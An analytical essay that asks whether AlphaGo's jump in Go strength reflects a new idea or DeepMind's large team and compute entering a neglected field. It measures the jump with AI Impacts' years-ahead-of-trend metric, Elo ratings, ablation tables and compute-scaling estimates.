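# Sudden jumps on AI milestones when large teams take up neglected problems

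## The argument, and how a jump is measured

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through scores, such as the playing strength of the best chess program or the share of test problems that a system solves. These scores usually rise in small steps, but occasionally one jumps. The best-known case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's AI company DeepMind. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Many observers saw these wins as a break in the trend and credited them to a new idea.

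Another explanation is the size of the project. Suppose only hobbyists and a few small academic groups have worked on a problem. Their best score rises slowly, limited by their spare time and modest computers. Then a well-funded organisation assigns a dozen or more specialists to the problem, with far more computing power than anyone had used before, and the best score jumps. People who see only the scores credit an insight, but much of the gain may come from money and staff that would have produced progress earlier if anyone had supplied them.

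A problem's prior effort is the people, money and computation (or "compute") that have already gone into it. A neglected problem is one whose prior effort is small compared with what a single large organisation could spend. If the argument is right, jumps should cluster on neglected problems when a large organisation starts work on them, and should be rarer where several well-funded groups already compete. Insight could still contribute, since large teams also hire people who have ideas. The question is how much of a jump remains above the resource-corrected trend, which is the progress one would have expected given the change in compute, data, staff and funding.

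### From Brundage to Christiano

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, laid the groundwork before AlphaGo's public debut in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015). He argued against speaking of a single "state of the art" because, for example, an image-recognition algorithm performs differently on an average consumer computer than on the world's largest cluster. He proposed tracking a separate state of the art for each level of resources and reporting the hardware, training data and amount of human tuning behind each. He also wanted models of AI progress to include research effort, measured in quality-adjusted research years or approximated by funding, as studies of clean energy technology had done.

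Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage applied the idea to Go in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, asking readers to correct for hardware, data and effort before judging the advance. The earlier program Crazy Stone was the state of the art for a small team with modest computers, while AlphaGo's largest version was the state of the art for more than a dozen leading researchers with a huge cluster. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend. But that trend came from small teams, so some improvement beyond it was predictable once a company put new effort, data and hardware into Go. He called it unclear whether AlphaGo beat a properly corrected trend, partly because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

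The argument came up again five years later, in a dispute over how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Paul Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra in September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the jump in Go. Christiano wrote that Go had moved so fast because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He still granted, based on a rough calculation, that DeepMind's later Go programs were about ten years ahead of schedule.

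### Elo, stones and compute

Any such estimate needs a unit of strength. An Elo rating is a number, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent scores on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A 200-point lead gives about 76 per cent and a 400-point lead about 91 per cent. The scale is less dependable at the top, and Christiano warned that programs that learn by playing themselves produce exaggerated Elo differences there.

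Go players have an older unit, the stone. The weaker player may place extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap in skill. Among amateurs, one stone is worth about one rank, while professional ranks are much closer together. Christiano used DeepMind's conversion of 230 Elo points to a stone, with some doubts about it. At that rate, a player who is one stone stronger wins roughly four out of five games without a handicap. Yudkowsky distrusted the unit, objecting that someone looking back can always hunt for a measure on which a surprising event looks predictable. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant only a fixed Elo difference, and that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

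Training compute is the total computation that goes into producing a system. Runtime compute is what the finished system uses for each move or answer. A Go program with more processors, or more seconds per move, can examine more positions and play better without any change to its code. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) adds a third use of compute, the search for a workable design, and supposes that this search takes much more computation than training. On that view, the cost of a final training run understates a rich team's advantage over a poor one.

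### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, devised a measure for jumps in any technology. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, its researchers collected past records on a measure and judged whether those records followed a straight line or an exponential curve. They then turned each new record into years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

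years ahead of trend = (new score − last score) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the last score

If a trend is exponential, the researchers use the logarithms of the scores. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the earlier yearly gain is the average between the first and last points of the stretch they treat as one trend. A discontinuity is "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least one hundred. It is "robust" if a researcher also judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend. Catching up after a standstill doesn't count, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once is a discontinuity of zero years.

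In an invented example, three amateurs write programs for a little-known board game, and the best rating climbs from 1,500 Elo in 2000 to 2,000 in 2010, or 50 points a year. In 2012 a company enters a program rated 2,600. The gain of 600 points equals twelve years of earlier progress. Only two years have passed, so the program is ten years ahead of trend and just counts as a substantial discontinuity. On the amateurs' old computer, the same program reaches 2,350. That gain of 350 points equals seven years of progress, so the program is now five years ahead. Runtime compute therefore accounts for five of the ten years. The other five reflect some mix of a better method, more training compute and a larger payroll, which a test on an old computer can't separate.

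The size of a jump depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the gain itself. If the amateurs had gained 100 points a year, the same 600 points would have equalled six years of progress and put the company four years ahead. Progress on neglected problems tends to be slow because few people work on them, so the same gain counts as more years of progress than it would in a busy field. Some of the link between neglect and large jumps therefore comes from the way jumps are measured.

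### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and fifteen had at least one of a century or more. The group counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. It judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, because most came from records that were too short, sparse or noisy to be reliable. Ten events account for all the discontinuities that were both robust and large. The group picked trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are.

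In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, went through the ten events and suggested possible causes. The table combines her suggestions with the group's figures.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a much faster rate of growth |
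| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's outsized project |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable in place of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Working cable after years without support |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Perhaps unusual demand for range over accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
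| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | Uncertain; perhaps a valuable site and a new design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics, massive spending, late understanding, a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Crossing at all requires very high speed |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

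Two of the ten fit the pattern of a single unusually large project. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and the only reason Grace could find for its size was that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. But Grace lists three other features of the bomb that could explain its jump just as well.

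Both cases depend heavily on the choice of measure or curve. Naval ships of the period were growing at an accelerating rate, and if one extrapolates that acceleration, the *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from 400 years to between 11 and 13. Nuclear weapons were a jump of seven thousand years in power per weight, but they did not clearly beat conventional explosives in power per dollar, although AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak.

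Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when more people work directly on them, though one of her tallies gives some support to the idea. Product features that are desirable but not the main point, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for all other measures. People may well put less sustained effort into such features, but the tally doesn't measure effort directly. Go was not among the 38 trends, though AI Impacts had wanted someone to study it. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere quotes the group's request for someone to measure Go programs' Elo gains "adjusted for hardware".

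### Four causes of an apparent jump

In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, an early list of cases, AI Impacts wondered whether fast progress comes from a great insight, a newly discovered phenomenon or a large upfront investment. A jump in AI scores could come from more resources, a new method, hardware that has just become sufficient, or a fault in the measurement.

If more resources caused a jump in a score, then staff, spending or compute should have risen above its own trend at the same time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step check for accelerating AI progress: put a number on progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model breaks it. One can apply the same steps to compute or headcount and see whether the breaks coincide. Even if they do, that doesn't prove resources caused the jump, since a company may raise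 its spending because a new method has started to work. An experiment would give stronger evidence, and Brundage suggested running older Go programs on a cluster like AlphaGo's to see how much of the gap would close.

A new method should keep its advantage at equal resources and lose it when developers remove the method and change nothing else. Faster progress after the jump is also a hint of a new method, but only a hint, because lasting new investment can speed up progress too. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards, as chemists explored related materials. After the *Great Eastern*, by contrast, nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

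Method and resources can also be hard to separate, because some methods help only at scale. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a new technique will probably follow its own scaling law, the curve that relates performance to resources. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a study in which some algorithmic innovations helped more when training used more compute. Testing such a method with little compute would understate its benefit. Comparing old and new systems at several levels of compute avoids this problem, which is what Brundage intended with his separate states of the art.

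A jump can also happen because hardware has only just become sufficient. This differs from neglect, because the same team with the same budget would have failed ten years earlier. Brundage thought that the AlphaGo project perhaps made sense only around 2016, and that the same algorithms on the computers of ten or twenty years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was a jump of this kind. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Once aircraft had a range of some 1,600 miles, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose in a single day to reflect sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed. One can test for this cause by estimating what the winning system's computation would have cost at earlier dates. If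 a rich organisation could have paid for it years before, the delay was a failure to invest.

Measurement alone can produce a jump. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend, quite possibly because nobody recorded the machines in between. The first telegraph cable broke the record for short messages, but a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that several benchmarks may reach their maximum in quick succession without any real acceleration, because nobody knows how hard each is relative to the others. The paper's framework estimates models' abilities across many benchmarks. On artificial data with a built-in acceleration, it detected the acceleration about three months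 after its start. For game programs, a simpler check is to look for missing entries. Brundage found that DeepMind's chart of AlphaGo's rivals left out the most recent ones, and thought that adding them would narrow the gap slightly without closing it.

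## AlphaGo and the small field it entered

### Go programs before 2015

Go is hard for computers because the number of possible games is enormous. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts around 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting position with a formula. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, reports that this approach had not been effective in Go, where positions are much harder to score.

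Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates from patchy records that the best programs were probably better than human beginners by about 1987. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a yearly contest for Go programs, could also play strong players in their early teens, with handicap stones. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the smallest handicap with which a program won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not change over another three years. Grace estimated that programs gained an average of about one stone a year over three decades, and attributed around half of that gain to faster hardware.

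The main advance of this period was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, published in 2006. The program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end, known as rollouts, and counting how many it wins, rather than by scoring the position with a formula. It stores the results in a tree of possible moves and runs more rollouts through the moves that have done well so far. A tournament DeepMind ran later gives a rough idea of the effect. GnuGo, which used older search methods, rated 431 Elo, while Fuego and Crazy Stone, which used tree search, rated 1,148 and 1,929. The gap overstates the value of the method, since GnuGo ran on one processor, Fuego on 16 and Crazy Stone on 32.

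Few people worked on these programs. Grace listed nine as the work of one or two people, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and five more as university group projects, including Fuego. The programs also ran on modest hardware. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and Zen used 8 in DeepMind's tournament, and Brundage, after a brief search, found no rival program using more than about 36. Even so, one version of Zen gained nearly one amateur rank, or dan, a year between 2009 and 2013 on KGS, an online Go server for people and programs. Progress in the highest KGS rank then slowed for a while, and by 2015 Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur.

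Two Facebook researchers, Tian and Zhu, also did most of the work on the Go program darkforest, starting in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). It predicted the next move with a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers a computer tunes on examples. They trained it on four GPUs (graphics processors, which suit neural networks) in a single machine, as *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go* (2017) describes. They then added tree search, as described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015). The result, darkfmcts3, held a steady 5 dan on KGS, which they considered on par with Zen and Crazy Stone, and took third place in a KGS tournament in January 2016. So two people had caught up with the best existing programs in about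 eight months. They had Facebook's hardware, and the largest version of darkfmcts3 ran on 64 GPUs, but their speed suggests that neural networks would soon have improved Go programs even without DeepMind.

### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind built AlphaGo in four stages, three of training and one of search.

The first stage was supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. The team took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs (6 to 9 dan) had played on KGS, and trained a 13-layer network to predict each player's next move. This policy network gives every legal move a probability. It predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier network from another group. The team also trained a much simpler model to play the rollouts. It was right only 24 per cent of the time, but it chose a move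 in 2 millionths of a second, compared with 3 thousandths for the network.

In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program adjusted the network to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This changed the aim from imitating people to winning. The new network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11 per cent against it.

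The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. The team first trained it on human games, but this failed because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the outcomes of whole games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team solved this by having the program play itself and taking one position from each of 30 million games. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as a large batch of rollouts with the stronger policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

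During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. Starting from the current position, each simulation follows the move with the highest sum

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore begins with moves that a strong human might play, and relies more and more on its own results as the visits add up. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it in two ways, with the value network (v) and with one rollout to the end of the game (z), and combines them:

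V = (1 − λ)v + λz

The team set λ to 0.5, giving both scores equal weight. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. The original policy network worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained on self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

None of these components was entirely new. Other groups had trained networks on expert moves, and programs had learned backgammon and draughts through self-play. According to the paper, its contribution was the deep networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and the search that combines them with rollouts.

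### What each component added

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with components removed. The tests ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, with five seconds per move. When the team removed the policy network, a simpler model supplied the move probabilities.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
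| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The version in the last row is close to a traditional Go program. It rated 472 points below Crazy Stone despite having more CPUs, so DeepMind's tree search was not especially strong by itself. The two networks added 1,433 points on the same machine, though they also used GPUs that the stripped-down version left idle.

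The full AlphaGo program rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. Removing the value network cut that lead by roughly half, to 487 points. But darkfmcts3, which also combined a policy network with tree search and rollouts, was only about level with Crazy Stone on KGS. This suggests that DeepMind gained several hundred points by using known techniques better, whether through training, engineering or hardware. The comparison is rough, because darkfmcts3 did not play in DeepMind's tournament and the value of one component depends on which others are present.

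### People and processors

Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, larger than the team behind any earlier Go program he knew of. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and credits eight with the search and twelve with the neural networks, with several people in both groups. Some, such as David Silver and Aja Huang, had already worked on computer Go for years, so DeepMind started with experience in the field.

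Training AlphaGo used 50 GPUs for about three weeks on human games, one day on self-play and one week on the value network, or about 1,450 GPU-days in total. That total excludes failed experiments and the computation used to generate the 30 million self-play games.

For the tournament, DeepMind gave every program except the largest versions of AlphaGo a single machine with the same specifications, and used the best hardware setup each program supported. The table compares AlphaGo's ratings at different sizes with those of its rivals.

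| Program | Developers | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | One or two people | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Zen | One or two people | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | Rémi Coulom | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 15 to 20 people | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Same team | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Same team | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Same team | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
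| AlphaGo, distributed | Same team | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | Same team | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | Same team | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | Same team | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage used these figures to argue that hardware had played a critical role. With one GPU, he wrote, AlphaGo would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that used neural networks and briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

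The claim about one GPU is roughly right. AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 252 points in that setup, a little over one stone, or about 81 expected wins in 100 games. That lead may understate AlphaGo's strength, because it had two seconds per move in the hardware tests while Crazy Stone had five. Zen19X's extra rank would be worth about 230 points, putting it just below the one-GPU AlphaGo.

The single-GPU version of AlphaGo is a poor guide to how much the program depended on a huge cluster, because one GPU had to run both neural networks and was probably a bottleneck. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, to 809 above Crazy Stone, enough to win about 99 games in 100. Going from there to 280 GPUs and forty times as many CPUs added only another 430. A hobbyist or university group could easily afford a workstation with two GPUs in 2015, so the cluster can't explain most of AlphaGo's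 lead over its rivals. The cluster did matter against professionals, since even the eight-GPU version rated slightly below Fan Hui's 2,908.

Running on a single machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs. Handicap games confirm the size of the gap. When AlphaGo gave its opponents four stones, it still beat Crazy Stone 77 per cent of the time, Zen 86 per cent and Pachi 99 per cent. These results do not correct for AlphaGo's month of training on 50 GPUs or for the size of its team.

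### What forecasters had expected

Silver and his co-authors wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. One of their sources was a 2014 *Wired* article in which Coulom gave a similar estimate. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

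Others expected superhuman Go sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted it within four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. If Yamashita had repeated the exercise in early 2015, the later slowdown in KGS ranks would probably have pushed his date back. At a conference that year, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on computer poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, and he thought the claim that AlphaGo came a decade early rested on selected opinions.

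One of these forecasts bears directly on the argument about neglect. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled a gathering of specialists about a year before AlphaGo's public debut. They had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. If his recollection is accurate, some experts had the right explanation before the event, and the forecasts that put success a decade away were wrong because they assumed the field would stay small. The evidence is thin, though, because Brundage reported the conversation only after the result was known, and it included no date or estimate of how much faster progress would be.

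By the time of the Lee Sedol match, forecasters had adjusted their predictions. Users of the prediction sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo roughly a 65 per cent chance of winning. Brundage extended the relation between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes of thinking per move and estimated a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's level. He warned that extra hardware might help less at higher skill levels, but he also expected DeepMind to improve the program itself before the match.

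### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

Fan Hui played AlphaGo from 5 to 9 October 2015. He was a 2-dan professional and had won the last three European championships, but was well below the world's best players. AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 and then hired him to help improve the program.

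In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains that the program had changed a good deal in five months. The team had enlarged both networks and trained them for longer. They now trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and they repeated this process several times. DeepMind also replaced the GPUs with 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. The paper gives this version an Elo rating of 3,739, about 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui.

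A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017. In May AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Andy Okun, who covered the match, reported Silver's explanation that the team had trained this version entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves. By then AlphaGo's own games were the best data available. Grace takes 2017 as a reasonable date for superhuman play, which means Go programs took about thirty years to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond that of the best player.

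DeepMind's last major Go program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned without any human games. It replaced the two networks with a single one, which takes a position and returns both move probabilities (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). Training repeats a simple cycle. For each move in a game against itself, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The training program then adjusts the network to bring p closer to the search's move probabilities (π) and v closer to the actual result (z). In mathematical terms, it reduces

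(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the last term discourages extreme values. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. The program no longer needed rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and covered 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it later beat that version 100 games to 0 while using 4 TPUs against 48. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. It produced a program with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, which it beat in 89 of 100 games. Self-play exaggerates Elo ratings, so the team tried to limit this by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation, but there are no human results to calibrate the ratings above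 Lee's level.

To separate the effect of network design from that of the training games, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games and paired each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which layers can pass their input forward unchanged, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Since the training games did not change, these gains came from better methods. But the residual design came from image recognition, where many groups were already competing, so part of the progress in Go came from research that a count of Go programmers would leave out.

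AlphaGo Zero ran on far fewer processors than the version that beat Fan Hui but took far more computation to train. OpenAI estimates that its training took 300,000 times as much computation as that of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet needed about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), so AlphaGo Zero needed roughly 1,700. OpenAI aims for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Under its assumptions about GPU speed and utilization, the original AlphaGo's 1,450 GPU-days come to only 2 to 5 petaflop/s-days, excluding the computation for the self-play games.

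Most of the computation went into producing games. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would have taken one machine about twelve years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed around 1,500 such machines. A hobbyist in 2015 could have afforded the hardware to run a strong version of AlphaGo, but nobody outside a few very large organisations could have trained AlphaGo Zero this way in 2017.

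## Correcting AlphaGo's jump for compute, staff and funding

### Christiano's estimate

By October 2017, DeepMind's best Go program was more than 3,000 Elo points stronger than the best programs of a few years earlier. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to estimate how many years of progress that gain represented. He changed his estimate several times, and his reasons show which assumptions matter.

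Christiano first measured the jump in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year before DeepMind arrived, and the best had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra runtime compute, which left the gain close to the old trend. But he thought this count understated the jump, because that AlphaGo was a prototype that DeepMind was still improving quickly. AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero, the name of a later program) gained about eight more stones. He estimated that DeepMind was then seven to ten stones ahead of trend, about three of them due to compute, or perhaps six years ahead of schedule. After allowing for inflated ratings, he still put the lead at about five years.

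When Yudkowsky objected to the stones, Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo. He took the old rate as about 200 points a year and put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of earlier progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

He subtracted at least two years for better runtime hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. He later added to the same message that his best overall guess was ten years.

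The result is sensitive to the earlier rate of progress. At DeepMind's conversion rate of 230 points per stone, progress of one stone a year is 230 points a year, so 3,200 points equal about fourteen years of progress. AlphaGo Zero is then nine years ahead of trend instead of eleven.

A much slower published rate, 84 Elo a year, is misleading here because it is on a different scale from AlphaGo Zero's gain. Dividing the gain by that rate would put AlphaGo Zero 33 years ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of games between Go programs and people, and found that programs had gained an average of 84 Elo a year since the 1970s. But it converted ranks into points on the European Go Federation's scale, where a rank is generally worth 100 points. The 84 points are therefore a little under one rank a year, which agrees with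 Grace's estimate of about one stone.

The starting point is uncertain too. Christiano did not name the 2012 program, but Crazy Stone's rating in DeepMind's 2015 tournament was 3,256 points below AlphaGo Zero's, which is close to his figure. If the baseline is the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, only two years passed and AlphaGo Zero was about fourteen years ahead. If the count starts in 2012, the baseline should be one or two ranks lower, because the best programs rose to 6 dan between 2012 and 2015, and the lead is then twelve to fourteen years. Both estimates are larger than Christiano's eleven years.

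All these figures describe a gain over several years, whereas AI Impacts compares each new record with the previous one. The table shows both measures, using 200 Elo a year and Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 as the baseline. The fourth column keeps Christiano's start date of 2012. The first step in the last column takes 2015 as the date of Crazy Stone's record.

| Program | Date | Elo | Years ahead, counting from 2012 | Years ahead of trend in this step |
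|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui match | October 2015 | 3,140 | 3 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol match | March 2016 | 3,739 | 5 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 10 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 11 | 1 |

No single step reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. This fits Carl Shulman's claim, in the 2021 discussion *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, that software progress on measures such as Elo is "not drastically jumpy (like 10 year gains in 1)". DeepMind built its lead by setting four records in two years. A large team that keeps working would produce this pattern, but so would one good idea that takes two years to develop fully.

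### Stones and inflated ratings

Yudkowsky distrusted the count in stones and thought that going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted the amateur ranks of the earlier programs, which they might have earned only under narrow conditions such as timed games. The eight further stones also surprised him; he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

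Christiano's estimate rose from five years to about ten when he calculated it directly in Elo, so Yudkowsky had reason to distrust the first version. If the 2012 programs were also weaker than their ranks indicated, the gain since then was even larger.

Elo has a weakness that matters most for the later versions. As Jones (2021) notes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, it assumes a consistent order of strength, an assumption that fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains against its own earlier versions may become especially good at beating them, so the rating gap between two versions can be larger than it would be if they were rated against other opponents.

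About 1,450 of AlphaGo Zero's points lie in the uncalibrated range above the version that played Lee Sedol. If a quarter of those points are inflation, the lead shrinks by just under two years. A stricter approach is to count progress only up to the version that played Lee, which was about five years ahead. But AlphaGo Master's wins against top professionals showed that this leaves out real progress.

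### What extra compute buys

To correct for compute, one needs an exchange rate between compute and strength. In most studies of board games, each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of Elo points:

Elo gain = k × log₁₀(C₁ ÷ C₀)

C₀ and C₁ are the old and new amounts of compute, and k is the gain from ten times as much.

For Go before AlphaGo, Grace drew on two experiments in which programmers let the same program play more rollouts per move. In the middle of the range, each doubling added roughly 100 Elo, enough to win about 65 per cent of games against the same program with half the computation. The gain shrank with each doubling, and programs spread over several machines without fast shared memory benefited less. These results fit her estimate that hardware accounted for about half of progress. If compute doubled about once a year, it would have added roughly 100 of the 200 points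 gained annually.

Thompson and colleagues analysed 104 results since 1990 and found that a program with ten times the compute was on average 246 Elo stronger. Compute explained 49 per cent of the variation in strength, the lowest share in the five fields they studied, and the typical error was almost 400 points. Algorithms improved over the same period, which may account for some of the 246 points. Thompson and colleagues argue that the effect of compute is causal, citing tests in which engineers ran the same system with more compute.

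Two problems make their figure less reliable. They report that compute doubled every year and that it grew by a factor of a hundred billion, but thirty years of doubling gives a factor of only about a billion. It is also uncertain which rating scale their points are on. If they are European points throughout, 246 points are about two and a half ranks, which would be roughly 570 points on DeepMind's scale.

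Jones measured the effect of training compute in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and compared them with a program that plays these boards perfectly. Over most of the range, ten times the training compute added 500 Elo. Networks trained with very little compute played no better than random, and perfect play set an upper limit. Strength rose smoothly with compute, without the sudden jump that Jones had thought might occur if a network found a key insight.

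*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same logarithmic relation in Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), developers can use such relations to choose the best network size for a given budget before training starts. An organisation that already has the method can therefore predict roughly how much a larger budget will improve performance.

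The table compares these rates with the one from DeepMind's own hardware tests, in which AlphaGo gained 430 points between 2 and 280 GPUs.

| Evidence | Type of compute | Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go experiments collected by Grace | Runtime | About 100, falling | About 330, falling |
| Go programs since 1990, Thompson and colleagues | Runtime | 74 | 246 |
| AlphaGo, from 2 to 280 GPUs | Runtime | 60 | 200 |
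| Hex, Jones | Training | 150 | 500 |

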